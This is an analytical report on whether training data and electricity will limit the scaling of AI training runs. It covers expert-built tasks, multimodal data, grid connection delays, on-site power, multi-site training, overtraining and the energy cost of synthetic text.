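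Developers can't get good tasks quickly just by spending money. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard" but that managing them and checking their work is. Developers also have to make sure that contractors don't have a chatbot do the job, because they would then be paying expert rates for synthetic data.

### Books, licensed archives and company records

Books and professional archives add little volume, but their text has been edited and checked. Anthropic has run a project to scan books, and by 2024 OpenAI had agreements with The Atlantic, TIME, Vox Media and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Epoch AI argued in 2024 that losing such sources to copyright restrictions would hardly reduce the amount of training text but could noticeably lower its quality and diversity.

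Company records show how people do their jobs from day to day, which published text mostly doesn't. An accounting textbook explains the rules, while a firm's files show which documents were missing, whom the accountant asked and how they settled the exceptions. Developers are trying to get access to this material through partnerships. Barber and Denain list Anthropic's with Benchling, which makes software for biology laboratories, and OpenAI's with the retail platform Shopify and the payments company Stripe. The terms are mostly secret, but Barber and Denain think these partners probably at least help to build tasks. Cursor, which makes a programming tool and trains its own models, can build tasks from its users' activity.

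Private records can be valuable in small quantities if experts help to interpret them. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) describes a project by the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and Snorkel AI, a data company, to find patients for clinical trials by their HER-2 status, meaning whether their tumours overproduce a particular protein. Specialists wrote eight rules for classifying medical records and refined them against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The resulting model classified 93 percent of cases correctly. It was a narrow classifier, much simpler than a general language model, but web pages could not have replaced the hospital's records.

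### Images, audio and video

Images and video are the only one of these sources that could match web text in volume. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the internet held about 10 trillion seconds of video and perhaps as many images. It counted each image or second of video as 22 tokens:

20 trillion × 22 ≈ 400 trillion tokens.

Publicly available audio would add another 50 to 100 trillion tokens. After allowing for quality, repetition and growth of the web, Epoch AI estimated the total for 2030, including text, at 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion effective tokens. It thought images and video could allow training runs ten times larger than text alone.

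The figure of 22 tokens per image is a guess about future efficiency. It is based on a compact method that stores an image in 32 tokens, using a smaller vocabulary than text does. Chameleon-34B, a model of that time, used 1,024 tokens per image. At that rate, the same images would count as 46 times as many tokens without containing any more information. The token count matters less than whether training on images makes a model better at language, and Epoch AI said there was too little research to tell.

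Several studies from 2026 have tested whether other data can help. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on 520 billion tokens of text, with or without another 520 billion tokens of visual data. Adding raw video made the model very slightly better at predicting web text of the kind it had trained on, and slightly worse at predicting a different collection of text. Adding captioned images made it slightly worse on both, probably because captions are written so differently from ordinary prose. According to the 2022 scaling formula, another 520 billion tokens of text would have lowered the loss by about 0.04. The visual data therefore produced almost none of the improvement expected from the same number of text tokens.

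*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) found that training on text helps a model understand images more than training on images helps it with language. Adding text to a fixed amount of visual data steadily improved the model's understanding of images. But adding up to 200 billion tokens of captioned images to 50 billion tokens of text slightly lowered its scores on language tests.

Spatial reasoning is an exception. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained models on 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion tokens of images with accompanying text. The average score on 16 text tests stayed about the same. But the models trained with images did better on questions about mazes and maps described only in words, and their lead widened as the models grew from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. They also needed an estimated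 5 to 17 percent more compute to predict text as well as a text-only model.

Models can also learn facts from images and use them in text. In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026), models learned certain facts only by learning to generate images, and could then answer some written questions about those facts. The transfer was limited and uneven.

The most encouraging result comes from reinforcement learning on visual tasks. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's report on its model, describes training the model to count objects, read charts and solve science problems that include a picture. Afterwards, its scores also rose on tests without images, from 84.7 to 86.4 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam, and from 84.3 to 86.4 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions. This before-and-after comparison doesn't show whether the same amount of practice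 on written problems would have helped as much.

So far, Epoch AI's 400 trillion visual tokens look like a poor substitute for text in building general language ability. Transcribing speech would be a more direct use of video, but it would yield only about 30 trillion tokens before filtering, even if all 10 trillion seconds of video contained speech at 150 words a minute.

### Is data now a tighter limit than compute?

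The AI researcher Will DePue (2026), in *A Stargate for Data*, argues that a lack of data now limits how fast AI can take over tasks. He says the internet was a one-time source of free training data that developers have nearly used up, and that they are also running out of hard tasks for reinforcement learning. He thinks current methods could automate most knowledge work if developers had data covering every program, procedure and unusual case. Much of that data is in private files, and some exists only in people's heads.

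DePue estimates that developers already spend about $7 billion a year with data vendors and expects them to spend over $100 billion a year on data by 2030. Spending would have to nearly double every year to reach that. He also calls growth of more than tenfold "quite reasonable", but tenfold growth gives only $70 billion. If the whole market grew 70 percent a year, as Mercor did in the first half of 2026, it would reach about $58 billion. The $7 billion leaves out the developers' own data teams, which may account for part of the gap. Annual spending in the tens of billions seems plausible on current trends, but $100 billion would require faster growth.

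His argument concerns a shortage of data about particular kinds of work, whereas Villalobos and colleagues forecast a shortage of general text. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens of general text, and a developer who runs short can repeat it, rephrase it or loosen the filters. Data about particular work is tiny by comparison. At $200 to $2,000 per task, a billion dollars buys between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. With 1,000 tokens of instructions each, even 5 million tasks come to 5 billion tokens, or 1/8,000 of Llama 4 Scout's training set, so buying them would not noticeably increase the supply of general text. Conversely, another 100 trillion tokens of web pages might contain very little about how an insurer handles a disputed claim.

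DePue's main evidence is that AI systems do worst where public data is scarce. He thinks the leading models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software engineering if they had as much training data for those fields. This is plausible, but software also has the advantage that a computer can test whether a program works. If that explains much of the difference, buying a law firm's archives will help less than he expects until someone finds a reliable way to grade legal work.

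Spending patterns only partly support his claim. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments in the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. Companies that found that data limited them more than compute would normally shift money towards data until spending on the two was closer. The gap suggests either that extra compute still improves models enough to justify the spending or that developers can't buy good data fast enough, and the trouble with quality control makes the second more likely.

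The main argument against DePue is that models could be trained on less data. A person can learn a subject from one textbook, whereas a model may need the equivalent of hundreds, so there is room for improvement. In experiments with scarce text, Kim and colleagues matched the results of a standard recipe that used about five times as much, and Lu and colleagues turned each expert question in finance into about 40 useful problems. DePue accepts that much better methods may come, but thinks their timing is too unpredictable to plan around. He adds that even a perfectly efficient learner cannot learn from data that does not exist.

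One reader's reply to his essay proposes that models learn on the job, inside the company that owns the data, without passing anything back to the developer. Companies would then not have to sell the knowledge that gives them an edge, which they are reluctant to do. This would also address DePue's point about missing data, since the model could ask colleagues, see the results of its decisions and pick up procedures that nobody has written down. A limited form already exists. Foody describes companies that take an open-weight model and train it further for their own purposes, using a fraction of a leading laboratory's resources. But this takes a separate round of training and evaluation, so the model still doesn't learn as it works. Anything a model did learn on the job in one hospital would also stay there, so the next hospital would have to teach it again.

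## Will electricity limit the size of training runs?

In 2024 Epoch AI forecast that electricity would probably be the first limit on the size of training runs through 2030, but only above about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 400 times the estimate for Grok 4. The power supply for AI has since grown faster than that forecast assumed. But American grids are running short of spare capacity, so more of the new supply has to come from power plants that serve data centers directly.

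### From 27 megawatts to 6 gigawatts

Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the servers, network and cooling brings this to 1,700 watts. The run therefore needed

16,000 × 1,700 W ≈ 27 MW,

about as much as 23,000 American households use. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, which would make the largest run of 2030 about 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected the power to grow much less. Chips would do four times as much work per watt, and calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of the more precise 16-bit ones would double that again. Runs would also last three times as long, which spreads the same energy over more days. Together these gains come to 4 × 2 × 3 = 24, so the run would need

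27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 6 GW.

That is only half a percent of what all American power plants can produce, but it is a huge load for one customer. The largest aluminium smelters use around 1 GW.

The estimate depends heavily on the length of the run. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months, because a model that trains for too long is out of date on release. Runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and at that rate would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The table shows what a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need in 2030, assuming the eightfold gain from better chips and 8-bit numbers.

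| Length of run | Power needed |
|---|---|
| 72 days, as for Llama 3.1 405B | 17 GW |
| 100 days | 12 GW |
| 216 days, as Epoch AI assumed | 6 GW |
| 270 days, about nine months | 4.5 GW |

Epoch AI's assumption stays within the nine-month limit, but developers may not want to wait that long. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a paper that the American power industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI, notes that many recent runs lasted close to 100 days. It expects run lengths to grow by only 10 to 20 percent a year. Power then has to grow faster:

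growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in length).

The middle of EPRI's ranges gives 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15), or about 2.6-fold a year. EPRI forecasts that the largest run will use 1 to 2 GW in 2028 and 4 to 16 GW in 2030, so 6 GW is now towards the low end of the 2030 range.

### Power against the other limits

Epoch AI also worked out the largest run that each of four limits would allow in 2030.

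| Limit | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

The order goes by the middle of each range, but the ranges overlap so much that the order is only a best guess. Data has the widest range, mainly because nobody knows how much images and video can replace text. Latency is the minimum time a batch of text takes to pass through the model. Training has to process batches one after another, so only a certain number fit into nine months, but that limit is far off.

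Epoch AI assumed that the power capacity of American data centers would grow by 15 percent a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company could put about 26 percent of the AI capacity, or 8 GW, into one run. Allowing for uncertainty in each step widened the estimate to between 2 and 45 GW.

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would also take almost 20 million H100 equivalents. If one company could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. Epoch AI ranked chips as the second-tightest limit, after power, but thought that power would be easier to expand. The energy industry has many suppliers, and the United States added 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010, while advanced chips depend on a few factories for packaging and memory.

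### How the forecast looks in 2026

AI data centers worldwide could draw about 30 GW by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If half of this was in the United States, as EPRI assumes, American AI capacity grew from about 3 GW to 15 GW in two years. At the 60 to 70 percent yearly growth that EPRI expects, it would pass 30 GW in 2027, three years earlier than in the 2024 forecast. The counts may not cover the same equipment, but that could explain only a small part of the difference.

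Single sites have grown just as fast. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest in November 2026 was New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. xAI's Colossus 2 had 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. About four in five of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Cooling adds 20 to 40 percent to the power a site needs.

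The record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth of about 2.3-fold a year. A separate analysis by Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year. The difference is consistent with chips becoming roughly 40 percent more efficient each year.

Known training runs have used far less power than these records. EPRI puts the figure at 22 megawatts for GPT-4 and about 150 for Grok 3 and Grok 4. In May 2026 Meta's Prometheus site had the computing power of 760,000 H100s. If each again sustains 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, the site could complete 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, five times as much as Grok 4 took. Fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4 would reach the same level by mid-2026, so the largest sites have kept up with the trend in training compute. It is unknown whether any developer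 has used a whole site for one run.

The next doubling looks slower. Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, the largest site on Epoch AI's list of projects, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, a little over twice New Carlisle's capacity about 18 months earlier. But the list includes only sites where construction has begun. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so the list could still be missing a bigger site for late 2028.

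Epoch AI dates the start of construction from the first visible land clearing or from permits, so the two-year figure excludes any years the developer spent beforehand finding the site and negotiating for power.

### Why power is hard to deliver

The United States has more generating capacity than it needs on most days. Its plants can produce about 1,200 GW but produced only 477 GW on average in 2023, because a grid needs enough capacity to meet demand on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings. In Texas, 42 percent of capacity sat idle for half of 2024, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). The difficulty for data center developers is getting a gigawatt to one site by a certain date.

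Before connecting a power plant or a large data center, the grid operator simulates the network at peak demand, finds the lines and equipment that would overload, and estimates the cost of upgrading them. Most operators take requests in order of arrival. Developers file speculative requests, or file the same project in several places. They have withdrawn 72 percent of requests since 2000. When one project drops out, the operator may have to repeat the studies for the projects behind it in the queue. The median wait for a new power plant rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

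Waiting for equipment adds to the delay. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that gas turbines and the transformers that connect power plants to the grid now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. A new gas plant therefore takes at least four years instead of two. New transmission lines have taken more than ten years on average since 2005, partly because of permits. These delays can lead a utility that promised a data center developer 500 megawatts for 2027 to postpone delivery to 2029.

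Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who work for the research company SemiAnalysis, measured how much room is left on the grid:

headroom = firm supply − peak demand − required reserves.

Firm supply is the capacity an operator can count on when the grid is under most strain. American grids are expected to add barely 15 GW of it a year, compared with 21 GW of new data centers in 2026 alone, and to have a shortfall by 2027. Solar plants and batteries will each add more than 20 GW of rated capacity a year but much less firm supply, because solar plants all produce during the same hours and most batteries run out after two to four hours.

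The strain is clearest in PJM, the grid that serves the area from New Jersey to Chicago. Its auction for 2027–2028 fell about 6.5 GW short of the supply it needed. DiGangi (2026), in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*, reports that a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator warned of a reliability crisis by 2030. In the worst case, PJM would fail to meet demand at some point on more than 13 days a year, compared with the one day in ten years that its planning standard allows.

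Other evidence is less alarming. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation found no high-risk regions for the summer of 2026, although analysts told Larson that this was only a reprieve (*Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question*, 2026). New power plants are also connecting to the grid faster. A federal energy official said in October 2026 that a new plant could now connect in 375 days at best and in roughly two years or more at worst (The Vanguard USA, *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers*, 2026). New York's grid operator doesn't expect a statewide shortfall until 2033, and Business Standard's *New York faces looming power shortage as data centre demand surges* puts that shortfall at a modest 225 megawatts.

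Forecasts of shortage also depend on how many projects go ahead. Requests to connect data centers in Texas totaled 143.5 GW in October 2025, compared with the state's record demand of 85.9 GW. Mytton (2026) points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that an announcement is a claim on power and other resources, and that many claims never become consumption. EPRI's estimates of American data centers' electricity use in 2030 range from 383 to 793 terawatt-hours, compared with about 180 today.

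### Building power plants at the data center

The quickest way around the queue is to generate power on site. When xAI opened its first Memphis data center in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. It had 140 megawatts of computing running in 122 days. Nearby levels of nitrogen dioxide, a harmful pollutant, rose sharply after the turbines arrived.

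In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no AI data center planned with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power (*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*). By June 2026, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, many leading developers were planning sites in Texas with 5 GW or more of their own power, though only a few of these sites show signs of real progress. The SemiAnalysis group expects on-site plants to power well over half of new American data centers from 2028. Its forecast of 84 GW of new data centers in 2030 seems very high, however, because Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, expects all American AI data centers together to need about 100 GW by then if the trend continues.

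The shortage of large turbines has limited on-site power less than many feared. Buyers who could not get one from the biggest makers turned to fuel cells and ship-style engines, which are smaller and faster to install. Developers have also lowered their standards for reliability. Data centers traditionally aimed to run 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Many of Meta's AI sites aim for 99 percent, which allows about three and a half days. The lower target makes on-site power much cheaper because the plant needs less backup equipment.

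A site that generates several gigawatts from gas needs a large pipeline, and grid power is on average cheaper and more reliable. Most developers therefore plan to use their own plants only until they get a grid connection. Meta's Ohio campus is an exception, as it will never connect to PJM, the regional grid.

Solar plants with batteries are another quick option, since developers can build them in under two years. But it is hard to power a data center through the night and several cloudy days with batteries that empty within hours. Few developers would accept long interruptions with so much money tied up in chips. To avoid them, a developer can install many more panels and batteries than it needs on a sunny day, or keep gas engines as backup.

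### Switching off at peak hours

Since grids have spare capacity most of the time, a data center that can reduce its demand in the few worst hours needs much less new infrastructure. Researchers estimate that American grids could take 76 GW of new data centers if these cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent at peak times. That is equivalent to switching off completely for

0.0025 × 8,760 hours ≈ 22 hours a year.

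The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) discusses a Duke University report that puts the potential at roughly 100 GW. Either figure is several times total American AI capacity at the end of 2025.

Losing 22 hours seems minor for training, because a developer can save a copy of the model, stop, and resume when demand on the grid falls. The difficulties are mostly practical. To cut its demand quickly, a site needs suitable power equipment and software, and the grid operator has to trust it to make the cuts. The estimates also cover whole grids, and some of the spare capacity may be in places where a large site would overload the local lines. Ostrovsky remarks that data centers would already be cutting their demand this way if it were easy, though there are early proposals to solve the technical problems.

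Texas already offers power plants a similar arrangement. They can connect before grid upgrades are finished if they agree to stop supplying power when lines are full. This is a large part of why projects there connect faster than on any other American grid. Elsewhere, 87 percent of requests by capacity are for the slower full connection, because only plants with that connection can be paid for being available when demand is high.

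### Training across several sites

If no single site can get enough power, a developer can split a training run among several. Epoch AI designed an example that spreads 10 GW over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site is near a gas plant with spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre connect them. The run would take about 100 days and use 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

Each site holds a copy of the model and processes part of every batch of text. The sites then exchange and combine the corrections they calculated, and update their copies before starting the next batch. Epoch AI assumed 2,000 trillion training tokens and batches of 1.1 billion tokens, which makes about 1.8 million updates. Over 100 days, that leaves 4.8 seconds for each update.

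The exchange of corrections between data centers must therefore take less than about a quarter of a second to lengthen the run by no more than 5 percent. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fiber. Sending corrections for a model with 72 trillion parameters takes most of the remaining time, even over links with 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

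The weakest assumption is the batch size. Beyond a certain size, bigger batches hardly improve training, and Epoch AI extrapolated that point from much smaller experiments. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with batches of at most 63 million tokens. At that size, each batch would take only 0.27 seconds to process, and the same exchange could lengthen the run by up to 80 percent. Faster links would reduce the delay, at a higher but still moderate cost.

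Developers already do this over shorter distances. Google trained Gemini models in data centers in different metropolitan areas, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a run that one developer coordinated across many sites. Nvidia has tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model with two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Training over the ordinary internet, on computers that belong to many people, is much harder. Epoch AI found that such projects are growing about 20-fold a year but are unlikely to gather as much compute as the leading laboratories this decade.

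Companies still prefer one large campus, which has fewer points of failure and suits training methods that need constant communication between chips. Splitting a run means dealing with several utilities, permit systems and workforces. But a utility may be more willing to supply 400 megawatts than 5 gigawatts, because it could find another customer for the smaller amount if the AI company went bankrupt. Epoch AI expects developers to split runs when they need more than about 10 gigawatts, or earlier if they cannot find large enough sites.

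### Can developers buy their way out?

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes electricity as the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. This is the paper's starting premise, not the result of comparing power with chips.

In *Build AI in America* (2025), Anthropic expected to use data centers of 2 GW for a single training run in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028, if the United States could supply them. It expected American AI as a whole to need at least 50 GW by 2028. Construction takes up to two years, so a site for 2028 needed its approvals by 2026, and many approvals take years. Anthropic concluded that the country was not on track and that infrastructure could start to limit AI significantly by 2028. It was asking the government for faster approvals, which gave it a reason to stress the danger.

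The part about single runs looks right so far if each run has to fit on one site. No site on Epoch AI's list will have 2 GW for computing in 2027, and none will come near 5 GW in 2028. The national total looks more achievable. If American AI capacity was 15 GW at the end of 2025 and grows by 65 percent a year, it will pass 50 GW during 2028. A developer who wants 5 GW for one run by 2028 will probably have to combine sites.

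Epoch AI expects power supply to follow demand mainly because power costs little compared with chips. It calculated in 2024 that building and operating gas plants for a training run on H100s would add at most 20 percent to the cost of the chips. By 2030 this would rise to 40 percent, because the price of computing is falling faster than its energy use, so each dollar's worth of chips would draw twice as much power.

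Delay is far more expensive. At 2024 prices, a gigawatt could power about $18 billion worth of H100s. The computing a dollar buys doubles every two years, so chips that sit idle for a year lose about 29 percent of their value, or $5 billion. A gas plant of the same capacity, without carbon capture, costs about $0.9 billion to build. A developer could therefore pay several times the normal price to get power quickly and still save money.

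Developers cannot pay every turbine factory or grid operator to work faster, and when they all bid for the same equipment, some have to wait. But the companies with the largest training runs can usually outbid factories, utilities and smaller data centers, and they can pay for less efficient generators that others would reject. For these reasons, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect data centers to keep growing, even though they are among the most pessimistic about the grid. Both they and Epoch AI expect developers to get power, though with difficulty, so they disagree less about the size of future runs than their views of the grid suggest.

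Electricity supply seems more likely than not to keep up with the growth of training runs until about 2028. This is less certain for runs that need 10 GW or more, which exceeds the output of any power plant in the United States. EPRI's paper leaves open whether such runs will be feasible by 2030, even if they are spread across several sites.

### Training, experiments and users

A shortage of power for AI would not necessarily reduce the size of the largest training run. In 2025 Epoch AI found that AI's power demand was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users). Grok 4's training run drew 150 megawatts, about half a percent of the world's AI power capacity at the end of that year.

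The final training run is also a small part of developing a model. At OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, it accounted for less than a quarter of spending on computing for research and development, according to Ostrovsky. The rest went to experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models.

A developer short of power can therefore protect its largest training run by cutting experiments or capacity for users. Fewer experiments would slow progress in training methods, and less capacity for users would reduce the revenue available to pay for the next data center. A general shortage could therefore slow the improvement of models even while the largest runs kept growing.

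The three uses also need different kinds of power supply. Pretraining works best with a lot of power in one place, while a developer can serve users from many smaller sites. Reinforcement learning falls in between, because separate data centers can generate the model's attempts at tasks with little communication between them. A developer that uses a larger share of its compute for reinforcement learning therefore has less need for a single enormous site.

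### When chips run short first

China has plentiful electricity but a limited supply of chips. According to Anthropic, it added over 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added several dozen. Rui Ma, an expert on Chinese technology, toured the country's AI centres in 2025 and found that people there regarded energy for AI as a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025).

But American export controls restrict China's access to the most advanced chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own Ascend chips and has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, which by late 2026 was the largest AI data center by that measure.

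## Can a shortage of electricity lower the quality of training data?

A developer short of electricity trains with less computation and therefore needs less text, so the most direct effect of a power shortage is that the available good text covers more of its needs. A shortage can lower data quality only through developers' other uses of electricity. These include answering users' requests, generating synthetic text and filtering collected text, and saving power on any of them could leave developers with worse data.

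### Less compute, less text

Under the compute-optimal rule, D ≈ √(20C/6), so cutting the training compute C to a quarter halves the number of tokens D. For a run the size of Grok 4's, with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the rule gives about 41 trillion tokens. With a quarter of the power for the same number of days, it gives about 20 trillion, and the developer can leave out the worse half of its text. A developer that trained only on DCLM-Baseline, a strictly filtered collection of 3.8 trillion tokens, would go through it about five times instead of eleven.

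The model still gets worse, because it is half the size and is trained on half as much text. The 2022 scaling formula predicts an avoidable error of 0.11 instead of 0.09. But the training text is at least as good as before.

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, measure scarcity by a ratio:

α = available text ÷ compute-optimal text.

When α is below 1, the developer has to repeat text, rewrite it or use lower-quality text. Cutting compute by a factor of four doubles α. Yu and Xiong expect α to be around 10 percent for the next leading models. They assume these models will have 100 times more compute and so need ten times more text.

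Villalobos and colleagues also expected limits on electricity to slow the growth of training sets. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level in mid-2025, compute-optimal training sets will reach 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the compute used in the largest runs grew at that rate instead, compute-optimal training sets would reach 300 trillion tokens in late 2029, about two years later.

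### Overtraining to save power in use

A finished model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it processes, so a developer that overtrains a smaller model can serve more users with the same power. If it uses k times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, then

D ≈ √(20kC/6).

With the same training compute, fivefold overtraining multiplies the amount of training text by √5, or about 2.2, and divides the model's size by the same factor. The 5 × 10^26 FLOP run would produce a model with 0.9 trillion parameters instead of 2 trillion, and serving each token would take 55 percent less computation.

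Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, a study first presented in 2023, worked out how far developers should go. They fixed the quality of the model and looked for the size that minimizes training and serving compute together:

6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (tokens served).

A model with 13.6 billion parameters can match a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters if it trains on 2.84 times as much text. Training the smaller model takes 29 percent more compute, but serving it takes 55 percent less. If the model will process 10 trillion tokens for users, this reduces total compute by 28 percent. The reduction is small when there are few users. For a 7-billion-parameter model that will process only 100 billion tokens, the best replacement has 6 billion parameters and needs 1.18 times as much training text.

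Counting FLOP understates the advantage of small models. Chips typically do useful work at 40 to 60 percent of their peak rate in training, but this can drop to 1 percent when they generate answers, because they must produce tokens one after another. In one case Sardana and colleagues calculated, the usual compute-optimal model wasted only 1.3 percent of the FLOP but cost 36 percent more than the cheapest model of equal quality. Idle chips still draw power, so the saving in electricity should also be larger than the saving in FLOP.

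The text requirement may also be larger than the formula suggests. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The models' loss kept falling even at the highest ratios, but more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios predicted.

Newer ways of using models make overtraining even more attractive. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave each model several attempts at a question and counted a success if any attempt was right. With a fixed amount of compute per question, a smaller model gets more attempts. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters and 27 attempts succeeded 49.9 percent of the time, compared with 27.3 percent for the best compute-optimal model, which had 455 million parameters and two attempts. The two models were trained with the same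 amount of compute, on about 115 billion tokens for the small model and 9 billion for the large one. All the models tested had fewer than a billion parameters. The method is useful only where something can pick out the right attempt.

Developers have been moving in this direction. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* and, for the last two models, the *synthetic pretraining tracker*.

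| Model | Release | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 16 | 484 |
| Trinity Large | November 2025 | 43 | 1,308 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 38 | 713 |

The last four models are mixtures of experts. The ratio of 20 comes from models that use all their parameters for every token, so the last column exaggerates how overtrained these four are. The column still shows how much text they use for a given amount of compute. DeepSeek-V3 used 4.5 times as much text as the 2022 rule would give for its training compute, and GLM-5 used six times as much.

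Electricity is only one reason for the trend toward small models. Small models also answer faster and need fewer chips, and power is cheap compared with chips. But a company that cannot get more power at any price can serve more users only by using less power per answer, so a shortage would strengthen the trend.

A shortage of text, unlike a shortage of electricity, favors larger models, because after a few passes over the same text, enlarging the model helps more than repeating the text again. In the comparison by Lovelace and colleagues, the best model needs three times as much computation per token served as the model trained with the most repetition. A developer short of both text and power therefore has to accept either lower quality or fewer users.

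### What synthetic text costs in electricity

A developer that runs out of good text can generate more, which replaces a shortage of text with a demand for power. Suppose it wants 100 trillion tokens, more than twice what a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs, from a model with 100 billion active parameters. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, the total is

10^14 × 10^11 × 2 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP,

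or 4 percent of the training run.

Chips work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train a model, so generating text takes more chip time for the same number of operations. Niklaus and colleagues list the H100 hours used to make several synthetic datasets. A model with 70 billion parameters took about 352,000 hours to write 400 billion tokens. Not counting the work of reading the source pages, the chips ran at only about 4 percent of their peak rate. At 40 percent of the peak rate, the training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes 347 million H100 hours. The table applies the published rates to 100 trillion tokens.

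| Generator | H100 hours (millions) | Share of the training run's hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 3 | 1% |
| 70 billion parameters | 88 | 25% |
| 100 billion, scaled up from the 70-billion rate | 126 | 36% |
| The same, keeping one sample in three | 377 | 109% |

Over 100 days, the smallest generator would draw about 2 megawatts and the 100-billion-parameter generator about 84, while the training run would draw 230. If the developer throws away two of every three samples, generating the data with the 100-billion-parameter model would take slightly more power than training.

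Epoch AI reached a similar figure with a different method in 2024. It assumed that a generator could produce much better text by reasoning step by step, using ten times the usual compute, and calculated that making a training set this way would take about as much compute as training on it. Epoch AI called this very speculative. DeepMind set a precedent outside language when it used roughly 100 times more compute to simulate games for its Go program AlphaGo Zero than to train the program.

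Current practice is closer to the top of the table. For Nemotron-3 Nano, Nvidia used a model with about 3 billion active parameters to rephrase web pages into 2.1 trillion tokens. That comes to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2.4 percent of the compute for training Nemotron-3 Nano. A developer short of power can choose a small generator without losing much data quality. Even when Niklaus and colleagues trained a model with 6.2 billion parameters, it scored only 0.2 points higher with data from a 12-billion-parameter generator than with data from a 1-billion-parameter one.

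These figures leave out the experiments needed to find a good recipe. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that SYNTH, a fully synthetic collection, took 16,044 H100 hours in total, including 6,145 to produce the final text. The total doesn't include the calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that supplied examples for the smaller generators.

Yu and Xiong show that using more electricity for computation can make scarce training text more useful. They gave models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters only a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of text and trained a 1-billion-parameter generator to rewrite it. They used reinforcement learning to reward the generator for writing clearly, staying faithful to the source and covering what the model had not yet learned. Training on the rewritten text was equivalent to adding 3.4 to 5.2 times as many fresh tokens as simple repetition was. At 1.1 billion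 parameters, the average score on nine tests rose from 51.7 to 55.8 percent, and most of that gain survived further training on instructions. Training and running the generator took 27 percent of all chip hours for the smallest model and 19 percent for the 1.1-billion-parameter model. This share should keep falling as models grow, if a small generator remains good enough.

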